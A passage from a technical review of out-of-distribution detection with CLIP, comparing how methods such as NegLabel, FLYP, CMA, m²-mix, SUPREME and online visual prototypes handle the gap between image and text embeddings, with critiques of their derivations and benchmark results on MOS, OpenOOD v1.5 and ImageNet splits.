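$$\text{Uniformity}=-\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\|e-e'\|^2}\right],\qquad\text{Alignment}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\|i-t\|^2-\min_{t'}\|i-t'\|^2\right]$$

Uniformity measures how far apart the embeddings in a set of pairs $(e,e')$ are. If every pair had cosine similarity $s$, uniformity would equal $4(1-s)$, so higher values mean greater distances. Kim and Hwang measure it within images, within texts and between the two. They see a small gap when matching images and texts are closer together than embeddings of the same kind.

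In the alignment measure, $i$ is an ID image, $t$ is its correct class name and $t'$ is a competing text. For embeddings of length one, the measure equals twice the average margin between the correct name and its closest competitor. The competitors are the other ID class names in one version of the measure and OOD texts in the other.

| Measure | Zero-shot | CoOp | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity, all ID images and texts | 1.594 | 1.702 | 1.821 |
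| Uniformity, ID images | 0.874 | 0.874 | 1.395 |
| Uniformity, ID texts | 1.320 | 1.701 | 1.215 |
| Uniformity, all image-text pairs | 2.346 | 2.343 | 2.437 |
| Uniformity, matching image-text pairs | 2.141 | 2.073 | 2.124 |
| Alignment against other ID names | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| Alignment against OOD texts | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.068 |

FLYP clearly has a gap, since its matching image-text pairs are farther apart (2.124) than its images are from each other (1.395) or its texts are from each other (1.215). Kim and Hwang think this gap is why FLYP has a lower AUROC than the zero-shot model on MOS. But the zero-shot model also has a gap, with matching pairs about as far apart. A gap that stays about the same size during training may explain why FLYP improves so little, but it doesn't explain why FLYP would do worse than the zero-shot model.

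Judging by the alignment against OOD texts, FLYP even seems to separate ID names from OOD texts better than the pretrained model does. The correct name's average lead over the closest OOD text rises from 0.0175 in the pretrained model to 0.034 after FLYP. At NegLabel's temperature, a lead of 0.0175 gives the correct name about 6 times the weight of that text, and a lead of 0.034 gives it about 30 times the weight. So the harmful shift in the derivation does not seem to happen to the average ID image. It could still happen to the lowest-scoring ID images, because the averages don't show how those change.

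FLYP's small AUROC deficit also appears with MCM, which doesn't use negative labels. On MOS, FLYP with MCM is 0.27 points below the zero-shot model (90.36% against 90.63%). Switching from MCM to NegLabel raises AUROC by 3.21 points for FLYP and 3.15 for the zero-shot model, so by this measure FLYP uses the negative labels just as well. The FPR95 results support Kim and Hwang better, since the switch lowers FPR95 by 12.05 points for FLYP and 15.66 for the zero-shot model. On the far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, FLYP gains less from the switch than the zero-shot model on both metrics, but it also starts from better MCM results there and so has less room to improve.

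The strongest support for the diagnosis is that two training methods that narrow the gap detect OOD inputs better than FLYP on MOS with NegLabel. But these methods also change other properties of the embeddings, and the gap doesn't predict performance well across all methods. CoOp leaves a large gap, yet its AUROC of 94.10% is higher than FLYP's and slightly higher than one of the two methods'.

Both alignment measures also cover only ID images, but detection depends on OOD images too. FLYP could double the correct name's lead on ID images and still lose AUROC if OOD images also moved closer to the ID names. Checking this would require measuring the similarity of OOD images to the ID names and to the negative labels before and after training. Repeating FLYP with a frozen text encoder would also help, since the embeddings of the ID names and negative labels would stay fixed and any change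 in detection would have to come from the image embeddings.

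## Closing the gap between image and text embeddings, or working around it

If the modality gap keeps CLIP from making full use of negative labels, one response is to fine-tune both encoders with a loss that draws ID images and their class names together. The other is to keep CLIP frozen and compare each image with other images as well as with text. Methods of both kinds have lower error rates than FLYP on the MOS benchmark, but it is less certain that the improvement comes from closing or working around the gap.

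### The term that CMA adds

Kim and Hwang call their method cross-modal alignment (CMA). It trains on the same kind of image-caption pairs as FLYP and adds one term to each half of the contrastive loss. For an image with similarities $s_j$ to the captions in its batch, the added term is

$$-\lambda\log\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$$

and it falls as the similarities rise. FLYP's loss contains the same sum with the opposite sign, where it pushes captions away from the image. The two partly cancel, so the image half of the loss becomes

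$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{s_y}{\tau}+(1-\lambda)\log\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$$

where $s_y$ is the similarity to the image's own caption. The text half changes in the same way, and $\lambda=0$ gives FLYP.

Kim and Hwang describe the effect as a global increase in similarity between ID images and ID texts. Rearranging the loss gives a more exact description:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\left[-\frac{s_y}{\tau}+\log\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}\right]-\lambda\frac{s_y}{\tau}$$

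The bracket is FLYP's loss. CMA is therefore a slightly weakened FLYP plus a direct pull between each image and its own caption.

The gradient shows what this changes. If $p_j$ is the softmax probability of caption $j$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}=\frac{(1-\lambda)p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=y]}{\tau}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the others. Over all captions these derivatives add up to $-\lambda/\tau$, while FLYP's add up to zero. The invented example below has three captions, the first of them correct, and an exaggerated $\lambda$ of 0.1. Positive numbers mean that training raises the similarity, in units of $1/\tau$.

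| Probabilities of the captions | Pull under FLYP | Total | Pull under CMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | +0.100, −0.080, −0.020 | 0 | +0.190, −0.072, −0.018 | +0.100 |
| 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +0.100, 0, 0 | +0.100 |

Once the model is certain of the right caption, FLYP stops moving the pair, but CMA keeps drawing the image and its caption together.

CMA therefore constrains the overall level of similarity, while FLYP's loss does not. Lowering all of an image's similarities to the ID captions by 0.06 does not change FLYP's loss. With CMA at $\lambda=0.001$ and a temperature of 0.01, the same change raises the loss only slightly, by 0.006.

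CMA's training does not use the negative labels, so the loss does not stop them from moving towards the images along with the ID names. This might happen because both kinds of text pass through the same encoder. In Kim and Hwang's plots of the embeddings, OOD images and negative labels are also closer to each other after CMA, which should help detection, although no part of the loss rewards it. Kim and Hwang suggest training with negative labels next.

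### Does the energy-based derivation justify the term?

Kim and Hwang also derive the added term from an energy-based model, which turns a score into a probability distribution. They give an image embedding $i$ and a text embedding $t$ the joint density

$$q(i,t)=\frac{e^{i\cdot t/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the total equal to one. The logarithm of this density splits into $\log q(t\mid i)$ and $\log q(i)$. The first part is the log-probability of the text given the image, which the contrastive loss already estimates. The second, which Kim and Hwang call the generative term, is the log-density of the image embedding on its own, and FLYP ignores it.

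To estimate the generative term, they assume that the images belonging to a text follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. Its density is $C(\tau)e^{i\cdot t/\tau}$. Summing over the captions in the batch gives

$$\log q(i)\approx\log\sum_j e^{i\cdot t_j/\tau}+\log C(\tau)$$

They then drop $\log C(\tau)$ as a constant, which leaves CMA's term with the sign reversed.

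Omitting $C(\tau)$ is harmless if the temperature is fixed, but CLIP's temperature is learnable, and Kim and Hwang's pseudo-code takes it from the model. If the temperature changes during training, so does $C(\tau)$, and omitting it alters the temperature's gradient. With 512 dimensions and $1/\tau=100$, the derivative of $\log C$ with respect to $1/\tau$ is about −0.19. The complete formula would push the temperature down only when an image's average similarity to the captions, weighted by their probabilities, exceeds 0.19. CMA's version does so whenever that average is positive. At an average of 0.30, the missing term would have cancelled nearly two thirds of this effect.

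The practical effect is probably small, because the best $\lambda$ is only 0.001. CLIP's temperature also starts at its lower limit of 0.01, so it can't fall further if fine-tuning keeps that limit. Training CMA with a fixed temperature would show whether the effect is small.

Two other features of the derivation weaken it more. The first is that the generative term depends on the image only because Kim and Hwang replace an integral over all text directions with a sum over the captions in the batch, which occupy a small part of the sphere. Under the joint density above, the full integral has the same value for every image embedding because the sphere is symmetric, so the term would be a constant that training could not improve.

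The second is $\lambda$, the weight on the generative term. Maximising the joint likelihood corresponds to $\lambda=1$, at which the loss reduces to $-s_y/\tau$ and no longer pushes any caption away. Placing every image and text at the same point would minimise this loss, but the model could then classify nothing. Kim and Hwang instead treat $\lambda$ as adjustable, and the best value is 0.001, so the case for CMA rests on its results.

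### CMA on the MOS benchmark

Kim and Hwang compare CMA with FLYP and with m²-mix, another method that fine-tunes both encoders and narrows the gap. All models start from CLIP-B/16, and the figures are averages over the four MOS sets.

| Model | FPR95 with MCM | FPR95 with NegLabel | FPR95 with NegLabel and grouping | AUROC with NegLabel | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 43.63% | 27.97% | 24.35% | 93.78% | 66.60% |
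| FLYP | 38.44% | 26.39% | 23.48% | 93.57% | 82.58% |
| m²-mix | 38.02% | 24.40% | 22.03% | 94.05% | 82.67% |
| CMA | 39.18% | 19.93% | 19.27% | 95.13% | 82.64% |

With NegLabel, CMA lowers FPR95 by 6.5 points compared with FLYP at almost the same accuracy. Its FPR95 is lower on all four sets, at 1.65% on iNaturalist, 16.84% on SUN, 27.65% on Places and 33.58% on Textures. The Places result again needs caution, because if about 60% of those images contain ID objects, CMA must reject more than half of the images that do. Leaving Places out changes little, with an average FPR95 of 17.4% for CMA, 22.8% for FLYP and 24.0% for the zero-shot model.

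CMA's four AUROC values average 95.18%, slightly above the 95.13% that Kim and Hwang list. CoOp trained on 256 images per class averages 95.16%, so the recalculated average would put CMA level with it instead of just behind.

With MCM, CMA has no advantage over FLYP on FPR95, although its AUROC is about a point higher (91.43% against 90.36%). This is roughly what we would expect from the loss, because a general rise in an image's similarity to the ID names cancels out in MCM but can increase the NegLabel score. The contrast between the MCM and NegLabel results is better evidence for Kim and Hwang's diagnosis than the size of the gap is.

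When the negative labels are not grouped, CMA's FPR95 is 8.0 points lower than the zero-shot model's. Grouping them reduces the difference to 5.1 points. It lowers FPR95 by 3.6 points for the zero-shot model, 2.9 for FLYP, 2.4 for m²-mix and 0.7 for CMA. CMA presumably benefits least because accidental matches with negative labels do less damage after CMA.

Kim and Hwang did not repeat their training runs, but testing three different prompts partly makes up for this. CMA's FPR95 was 5.4 to 7.5 points lower than FLYP's with every prompt. CMA also did better on the far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, with 15.29% against FLYP's 21.26%, although its results on closely related classes are more mixed.

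### Too much alignment hurts

If a smaller gap were always better, a stronger pull would improve detection. Kim and Hwang tested four values of $\lambda$, and FLYP serves as a fifth.

| $\lambda$ | FPR95 with NegLabel | AUROC with NegLabel | FPR95 with MCM | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FLYP) | 26.39% | 93.57% | 38.44% | 82.58% |
| 0.0005 | 20.15% | 95.08% | 37.66% | 82.56% |
| 0.001 | 19.93% | 95.13% | 39.18% | 82.64% |
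| 0.01 | 23.35% | 94.83% | 41.27% | 81.96% |
| 0.1 | 31.61% | 93.19% | 46.80% | 81.12% |

At $\lambda=0.1$, CMA is worse at detection than the zero-shot model with either score. Its accuracy is still 81%, a loss of about 1.5 points, so a user who checked only classification might not suspect that detection had worsened more.

Halving $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.0005 makes almost no difference, but removing the term raises FPR95 by more than six points. This fits the gradient, since even a very weak pull can raise the overall similarity over many training steps if nothing opposes it. A strong pull interferes with the part of the loss that keeps classes apart, which may be why accuracy and MCM get worse at high $\lambda$. Kim and Hwang do not report how the embeddings are arranged at $\lambda=0.1$, so it is unclear whether the gap shrinks further or the classes overlap.

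### m²-mix narrows the gap with mixed embeddings

Changdae Oh and colleagues developed m²-mix to make fine-tuned models more robust, not to detect OOD images. As Kim and Hwang describe it, the method mixes image and text embeddings and uses the mixtures as hard negatives, which are wrong answers the model can easily confuse with the right one.

A mixture lies between the image region and the text region of the sphere, so while the regions are far apart, an image may be closer to a mixture than to its own caption. Training can correct this by moving the captions towards the images, which narrows the gap. CMA pulls each pair together directly, while m²-mix raises the loss when the regions are far apart.

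Kim and Hwang's measurements confirm that both methods bring matching image-text pairs much closer. On their uniformity measure, where lower values mean shorter distances, these pairs score 2.124 after FLYP, 1.014 after m²-mix and 0.725 after CMA. After CMA, matching pairs are about as close as images are to each other (0.719) and closer than texts are to each other (0.993).

These changes match the detection results only loosely. The correct name's cosine similarity exceeds that of the closest OOD text by an average of 0.034 for FLYP, 0.065 for m²-mix and 0.069 for CMA. m²-mix has almost double FLYP's margin, but its FPR95 is only 2.0 points lower, whereas CMA lowers FPR95 by another 4.5 points with barely any change in the margin.

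The distance between the average image and the average text gives a similar picture. If the similarities within each group varied little, its square would be

$$\|\Delta\|^2\approx\frac{2U_{\text{image-text}}-U_{\text{images}}-U_{\text{texts}}}{4}$$

where each $U$ is a uniformity value. This gives a gap of about 0.79 for the zero-shot model, 0.75 for FLYP, 0.44 for m²-mix and 0.48 for CMA. It is a rough estimate, but it suggests that m²-mix closes the gap at least as far as CMA does and still detects OOD images less well. CMA's advantage must then come partly from something else, such as how it treats the lowest-scoring ID images, which an average can't show.

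### SUPREME adds image prototypes to a frozen CLIP

Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, also attribute false acceptances to the gap but leave both encoders frozen. They argue that an OOD image can be close to an ID name because it shows something similar or merely because it happens to lie near that text on the sphere. They therefore also represent each class by an image prototype, the average embedding of labelled images from that class.

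The first test involved no training. It averaged two MCM scores, one computed with the text prototypes and the other with the image prototypes. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID, this lowered average FPR95 from 32.58% to 24.18% and raised AUROC from 94.48% to 95.79%.

Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the gap hurts detection. But the image prototypes also add information, because they summarise all the training images of the 100 classes. Tip-Adapter improved detection in a similar way by storing labelled images. In the same setting, CoOp, which learns better texts and uses no image prototypes, reached an FPR95 of 13.58%. The quality of the texts therefore seems to matter more here than whether the classes are represented by texts or images.

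They also prove that image prototypes increase the average difference between ID and OOD scores, under assumptions about how ID and OOD images are distributed. AUROC and FPR95 depend on how much the two sets of scores overlap, and a larger average difference reduces the overlap only if the scores do not also become more spread out.

Their full method, SUPREME, trains on 16 images per class and has three parts:

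- Image-biased prompts. As in CoCoOp, a small network adjusts the learned context to each image by adding a vector $m(I)$. SUPREME also adds a random vector $b$, drawn from a Gaussian that training fits to the values of $m(I)$. The noise is meant to keep the prompts from adapting too closely to the few training images. At test time, the mean of the Gaussian takes the place of $b$.
- Mappings between modalities. One linear map carries image embeddings to the text side, and another carries text embeddings to the image side. A cross-entropy loss trains the mapped embeddings to match the right class, and a second loss requires that mapping an embedding there and back restores it.
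- A score that averages four MCM values. It compares both the original image embedding and its mapped version with both the text prototypes and the image prototypes.

On MOS, SUPREME has an average FPR95 of 20.70%, close to CMA's 19.93%, while using a tiny fraction of the labelled images that CMA uses. Wang and colleagues list an average AUROC of 95.38%, but their results for the four sets average 94.98%, slightly below CMA's. SUPREME's ID accuracy is 71.8%, about the same as CoOp's and almost 11 points lower than CMA's. Computing the image prototypes from the full training set instead of 16 images per class lowers SUPREME's FPR95 only to 20.28%.

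FPR95 rises to 28.12% without the biased prompts, to 28.74% without the mappings, and to 26.02% with ordinary MCM as the score. Replacing the linear maps with small neural networks raises it to 25.24%, perhaps because the networks overfit.

It is less clear that SUPREME works by reducing the gap. The cross-entropy loss for the mappings, like FLYP's, depends only on differences between similarities, so it doesn't directly pull image and text embeddings closer together. Wang and colleagues measured a smaller gap afterwards, but the pattern across the image collections is odd.

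| Images | Gap, pretrained CLIP | Gap, SUPREME | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, SUPREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.868 | 0.614 | – | – |
| iNaturalist | 0.984 | 0.716 | 30.91% | 5.91% |
| SUN | 0.925 | 0.900 | 37.59% | 15.85% |
| Places | 0.910 | 0.896 | 44.69% | 26.18% |
| Textures | 0.937 | 0.927 | 57.77% | 34.88% |

An ideal method would bring ID images closer to the texts and leave OOD images where they are. SUPREME nearly does this on SUN, Places and Textures. On iNaturalist, the gap shrinks as much as it does for ID images, yet FPR95 improves most there. The gap is a distance between averages, and SUPREME evidently separates iNaturalist images in a way this distance does not capture.

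### Learning prototypes from the test images

Hu and colleagues go further and replace the text prototypes with visual ones. The idea comes from their proof that the best prototypes for labelled images are combinations of image embeddings. Let $z_n$ be the embedding of image $n$, and $\pi_{nk}$ the probability that the best prototypes assign it to class $k$. The best prototype for class $k$ then points in the direction of

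$$\sum_{n\in k}(1-\pi_{nk})\,z_n-\sum_{n\notin k}\pi_{nk}\,z_n$$

Each class's prototype is a sum of the embeddings of that class's images, with more weight on those it classifies poorly, minus the embeddings of images from other classes that it wrongly matches. This formula can't be used to compute the prototypes directly, because the probabilities in it depend on the prototypes.

Their lower bound on the distance between texts and best prototypes assumes fixed encoders and is probably zero on ImageNet. Even where it is positive, it has little bearing on detection. The part of a text embedding that no combination of image embeddings can reach is orthogonal to every image in the set, so it adds nothing to the text's similarity to those images. It only shortens the remaining part, which scales down the similarities for that class name. If the scaling is the same for every class name, the ranking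 of classes doesn't change. A text can therefore be far from the best prototype and still classify these images equally well.

The method that Hu and colleagues build on this argument is more convincing. It needs no labelled images and learns its prototypes while the detector is in use:

1. The prototypes start as the text embeddings of the 1,000 ID names and NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels.
2. Each test image gets an ordinary NegLabel score. At 0.95 or above, the method treats the image as ID and updates the ID prototypes. At 0.05 or below, it treats the image as OOD and updates the negative ones. Images in between change nothing.
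3. The final score uses NegLabel's formula with the updated prototypes in place of the texts.

For an image $z$, the update adds

$$\frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,(P_k-\pi_k)\,z$$

to prototype $k$ and rescales the result to length one. Here $P_k$ is the probability that CLIP's original texts give to class $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the probability from the current prototypes at a temperature $\kappa$ of 0.05. A prototype moves towards the image if the texts favour that class more than the prototype does, and away from it otherwise. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of images used so far, counted separately for ID and OOD. The factor $\eta/\kappa$ is therefore 2 for the first image and 0.02 for the ten-thousandth, so early images have far more influence.

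Hu and colleagues also give a convergence guarantee, which states that the average loss over a long stream approaches that of the best fixed prototypes. The proof assumes that rescaling two points to length one never moves them further apart, which is false. For example, the points (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are 0.2 apart before rescaling and 2 apart afterwards. The guarantee also defines success as agreement with CLIP's own predictions, which may be wrong.

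The measured results do not depend on the theorem. Over ten runs on MOS, FPR95 averaged 12.79%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points, and AUROC averaged 97.75%. NegLabel without the updates had an average FPR95 of 25.40% and an average AUROC of 94.21%. With the updates, FPR95 was 0.50% on iNaturalist, 5.00% on SUN, 28.55% on Places and 17.12% on Textures. CMA does slightly better on Places.

Part of this gain comes from updating the ID prototypes. A version that updates only these prototypes, uses no negative labels, and scores with MCM lowered FPR95 from 43.93% to 30.48%. The full method also learns from the OOD images it is tested on, as does InterNeg, which reached a similar FPR95 of 14.04% with text embeddings. Both results may be due more to seeing the OOD images than to replacing text with images.

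The method is not very sensitive to the order of the test images. FPR95 was 13.28% when all the ID images came first and 13.75% when all the OOD images came first. It stayed between 12.60% and 13.50% when the four OOD sets followed one another without a restart. Hu and colleagues did not vary the share of OOD images, which is between a tenth and a sixth when the test combines the whole ImageNet validation set with one OOD set. The detector would have much less to learn from if only one image in ten thousand were OOD.

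### Do the two approaches conflict?

The three methods use very different data, so their error rates do not form a fair ranking.

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet or test images it learns from | FPR95 on MOS | AUROC on MOS, as listed | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA with NegLabel | both encoders | about 1.28 million, labelled | 19.93% | 95.13% | 82.64% |
| SUPREME | prompts and mappings | 16,000, labelled | 20.70% | 95.38% | 71.8% |
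| Learned visual prototypes | class and negative prototypes | the test images, unlabelled | 12.79% | 97.75% | not reported |

Hu and colleagues claim that, with a frozen CLIP, better prompts and negative labels cannot remove the mismatch between text and images. Their theorem does not rule out CMA's approach, which changes both encoders and so moves both the text and image embeddings. Kim and Hwang do not claim that text is the only possible representative for a class. The two papers agree that the pretrained arrangement of embeddings is poor for detection but differ in what they change.

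Text also remains useful in the frozen methods. The learned prototypes start from text embeddings, and the original NegLabel score determines which images may update them. When Hu and colleagues started from LAPT's prompts, which are tuned for detection, average FPR95 fell further, from 12.79% to 10.16%, so better texts and visual prototypes seem to complement each other.

This suggests testing how much the gap matters by running the online updates on a model fine-tuned with CMA. If visual prototypes help mainly because they avoid the gap, they should bring little improvement once CMA has nearly closed it, but if they help because the test images carry new information, most of the improvement should remain. The comparison should include a stream with very few OOD images, where the benefit should shrink if the second explanation is right.

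The choice of method depends first on what data is available. CMA needs a large labelled training set, and Kim and Hwang used eight GPUs for their experiments, but the resulting detector scores each image independently. Learned prototypes need no labels, but their scores, like InterNeg's, depend on earlier test images, which makes a fixed threshold harder to check in advance.

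## Closely related classes, changed image conditions and field data

On MOS, CMA with negative labels detects OOD images far better than any classifier trained on the image encoder alone. But most MOS images show plants, scenes or surfaces that have little in common with the ImageNet classes. The ranking of these methods changes when the OOD classes are closer to the ID classes.

### Near-OOD results on OpenOOD v1.5

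In Kim and Hwang's comparison, full fine-tuning of the image encoder gives the best results on the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, provided the detector uses the energy score.

| Model and score | AUROC, SSB-hard | AUROC, NINCO | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, NegLabel | 71.32% | 77.09% | 74.21% | 75.85% | 66.60% |
| CoOp, 16 images per class, NegLabel | 78.72% | 84.20% | 81.46% | 62.96% | 71.95% |
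| CoOp, all images, NegLabel | 82.39% | 86.90% | 84.64% | 58.00% | 73.97% |
| Linear probing, energy | 68.80% | 78.14% | 73.47% | 83.67% | 79.22% |
| LP-FT, energy | 76.48% | 82.05% | 79.27% | 70.44% | 81.48% |
| Full fine-tuning, energy | 85.91% | 87.18% | 86.54% | 54.84% | 81.44% |
| FLYP, NegLabel | 80.59% | 83.33% | 81.96% | 63.66% | 82.58% |
| m²-mix, NegLabel | 79.72% | 84.93% | 82.32% | 60.35% | 82.67% |
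| CMA, NegLabel | 81.71% | 87.21% | 84.46% | 56.25% | 82.64% |

Full fine-tuning has an average AUROC about two points higher than CMA, entirely because of its results on SSB-hard. On NINCO, the two methods have almost the same AUROC, and CMA has a lower FPR95 (49.70% against 55.47%). CoOp with 512 images per class has a slightly higher AUROC on NINCO than either method, at 87.31%, even though both its encoders are frozen.

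The SSB-hard result is harder to interpret because Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of the images they checked. A detector that scored those images like any other ID images and rejected all the rest would have an AUROC of only about 79%, which both full fine-tuning and CMA exceed. Even if both methods ranked all the truly OOD images perfectly, full fine-tuning would have to rank an image with an ID object below a random ID image at least 66% of the time, and CMA at least 56%. Ranking such an image low may be reasonable if the object is in the background, but part of the lead could come from these images and not from better recognition of new classes. The lead disappears on NINCO, which has no such contamination.

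The choice of score matters more than the choice between these two models. With MSP, the fully fine-tuned model averages 77.16% AUROC, more than nine points lower than with energy and well below FLYP. Scoring image classifiers only with MSP would have made text-based detection look clearly better on near-OOD images too.

### Why visual detail may matter more than words

NegLabel's words are far from the ID names, so a photograph of an unlisted dog breed may well fit a listed breed's name better than any negative label. A classifier trained on images also has no label for the unlisted breed, but it has to learn differences in coat, ears and build to separate the listed breeds. A dog with only some of a breed's features may then get a lower top logit, and so a lower energy score.

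The three image-only models support this account. All three discard the text encoder and use the energy score, but they change the image features to different degrees. Average AUROC rises from 73.47% for linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, to 79.27% for LP-FT and 86.54% for full fine-tuning. LP-FT and full fine-tuning have nearly the same ID accuracy, so better classification can't explain their seven-point gap in AUROC. Feature distortion is unlikely to be the main problem on near-OOD images, because LP-FT changes the features less than full fine-tuning and still does worse.

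Kim and Hwang conclude that the advantage of text becomes less pronounced when the classes are similar. That holds for the comparison with image-only models, but negative labels still help. Replacing MCM with NegLabel raises near-OOD AUROC by 4.5 points for the zero-shot model, 4.4 for FLYP and 5.9 for CMA, compared with 3.2, 3.2 and 3.7 points on MOS. The larger near-OOD gains don't prove that negative labels are more useful there, because near-OOD scores start lower and have more room to rise.

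The comparison also changes both the training and the score, since the fully fine-tuned model is scored with energy and CMA with NegLabel. Training a linear head on CMA's frozen image encoder and scoring it with energy would help separate their effects. If this matched full fine-tuning on SSB-hard, CMA's weakness there would come from its text-based score. If it did much worse, the image features would be the more likely cause.

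### Half of the hunting dogs

The ImageNet splits allow a closer look because their ID and OOD images come from the same collection. In P1′, all the dogs are ID, and other animals and objects are OOD. In P2′, half of the hunting dogs are ID, and the rest are OOD, along with other four-legged animals. P3′ mixes many kinds of classes.

| Model and score | FPR95, P1′ | FPR95, P2′ | FPR95, P3′ | Average AUROC | ID accuracy |
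|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, NegLabel | 1.17% | 24.09% | 48.50% | 91.99% | 73.43% |
| CoOp, NegLabel | 1.20% | 26.75% | 48.82% | 91.70% | 75.10% |
| Full fine-tuning, energy | 2.60% | 18.19% | 39.92% | 94.11% | 84.74% |
| FLYP, NegLabel | 2.33% | 19.35% | 41.76% | 93.56% | 85.30% |
| CMA, NegLabel | 2.29% | 18.07% | 40.97% | 94.63% | 85.55% |

When all the dogs are ID, the pretrained model is better than either two-encoder method. It accepts about 136 of the 11,650 OOD images as ID, while CMA accepts about 267. Both error rates are very low, so ordinary words are evidently enough to distinguish a dog from a zebra or a chair. On P2′, both two-encoder methods are better than the pretrained model, with an FPR95 of 19.35% for FLYP and 18.07% for CMA, compared with 24.09% for zero-shot NegLabel.

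Even these figures make P2′ look easier than it is. Kim and Hwang also report zero-shot results on the original P2, which has the same ID classes but no OOD hunting dogs. The threshold is therefore the same, so the difference in the number of OOD images accepted is the number of hunting dogs accepted. NegLabel wrongly accepts 3.35% of the 2,750 images of other four-legged animals, or about 92 images. It accepts 24.09% of all 4,300 OOD images in P2′, or about 1,036. The other 944 must be hunting dogs, which is 61% of the 1,550 in the test. CMA accepts about 777 OOD images in total, so it accepts at most about half of the hunting dogs.

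The same subtraction for P3′ shows that zero-shot NegLabel accepts 29% of the images from the original unknown classes but 81% of those from the added negative classes.

To explain the results on P2′, Kim and Hwang say that full fine-tuning can separate breeds by visual cues alone, while the modality gap limits NegLabel. They point out that CMA, which narrows the gap, is the only NegLabel-based method to beat full fine-tuning on this split. But CMA's lead is 0.12 points in FPR95, or about five images, and FLYP, which keeps a large gap, wrongly accepts only about 50 more images than full fine-tuning.

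The models divide more clearly by whether training updated the image encoder. The zero-shot model, CoOp and LoCoOp have a frozen image encoder, and with NegLabel their FPR95 is between 24% and 27% on P2′ and between 48% and 60% on P3′. FLYP, CMA and full fine-tuning train the image encoder. With NegLabel for FLYP and CMA and energy for full fine-tuning, their FPR95 is between 18% and 20% on P2′ and between 39% and 42% on P3′. On these splits, a trained image encoder seems to help with or without text. The choice of score still has some effect, since full fine-tuning with ODIN has an FPR95 of 25.88% on P2′.

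The comparison favours the trained models in one respect, because Kim and Hwang tuned those models' training settings on the negative classes, which on P2′ are the OOD hunting dogs. Zero-shot NegLabel has no training settings to tune. The gain from training might be smaller without pictures of the unlisted breeds to tune on.

One of their figures is also probably a misprint. They list an AUROC of 93.78% on P3′ for full fine-tuning with MSP, which would be the highest on that split by four points, but the average they give for the three splits implies 87.45%.

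### Negative texts close to the classes

Negative texts help more on closely related classes if they are themselves related to the ID classes. Noda and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet-X, which splits classes with the same WordNet parent between ID and OOD, and on three other tests. All figures are AUROC, and the drop is the difference between the first two columns.

| Method | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Drop, in points | iWildCam | FMoW |
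|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.32% | 68.83% | 5.49 | 76.42% | 52.80% |
| GL-MCM | 75.36% | 70.79% | 4.57 | 72.46% | 52.85% |
| NegLabel | 72.15% | 68.50% | 3.65 | 78.74% | 53.73% |
| EOE | 77.07% | 71.76% | 5.31 | 62.71% | 55.45% |
| CLIPN-A | 77.08% | 69.81% | 7.27 | 61.60% | 55.89% |
| CoOp with MCM | 76.63% | 69.41% | 7.22 | 71.35% | 56.44% |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 73.74% | 68.40% | 5.34 | 65.50% | 55.99% |
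| NegPrompt | 80.95% | 75.14% | 5.81 | 57.62% | 56.33% |
| ID-like prompts | 67.42% | 62.28% | 5.14 | 60.18% | 51.37% |

The first five methods are zero-shot. The other four learn prompts, from one image per class for ID-like prompts and 16 for the rest.

NegPrompt scores highest on ImageNet-X at 80.95%, followed by CLIPN-A (a version of CLIPN) and EOE, which uses a large language model to generate likely OOD labels. All three use negative texts tied to the ID classes. NegPrompt's loss keeps each negative prompt near its class, and CLIPN builds a "no" text for every class name. NegLabel instead selects words as far as possible from the ID classes, and it does worse than MCM, which uses no negative texts.

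Prompt learning alone has a modest effect. CoOp is 2.3 points better than zero-shot MCM, while LoCoOp is 1.6 points worse than zero-shot GL-MCM, which uses the same score.

Results on the easier sets only weakly predict results on ImageNet-X. NegLabel has the highest AUROC of the nine methods on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O combined, at 94.83%, but ranks eighth on ImageNet-X. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the combined sets and ImageNet-X is only 0.22.

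CLIPN-A also does well on SSB-hard and NINCO. Noda and colleagues pooled the two sets and measured an AUROC of 82.51% for CLIPN-A, 76.91% for NegPrompt and 70.44% for NegLabel. SSB-hard is about eight times the size of NINCO, so it largely determines the pooled result. Weighting Kim and Hwang's figures by size in the same way gives about 86.0% for full fine-tuning, 82.3% for CMA and 71.9% for zero-shot NegLabel. CLIPN-A therefore appears to match CMA on these sets without training on ImageNet, although its ID accuracy stays at the zero-shot level. Kim and Hwang tested CLIPN only on MOS, so their near-OOD comparison omits what may be the strongest zero-shot method.

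InterNeg, a newer method, also narrows the gap between NegLabel and the fine-tuned models. It selects negative texts by their distance from ID images and adds more while it processes the test images. Xu and colleagues report that it raises near-OOD AUROC on OpenOOD v1.5 from 75.18% to 82.20%, about the same as FLYP. FPR95 falls only from 69.45% to 65.43%, a much smaller improvement than InterNeg's 11 points on MOS.

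This is probably because InterNeg adds new negative texts only from test images that already score low, so it misses images of unlisted breeds that score as high as listed ones. Those images largely determine FPR95.

### Do few-shot methods lose more under changed conditions?

ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected, restyled and corrupted images to both the ID and OOD sets. All nine methods do worse on it than on ImageNet-X. Noda and colleagues conclude that performance drops more for few-shot methods than for zero-shot ones, because training makes the prompts slightly dependent on the look of the training photographs.

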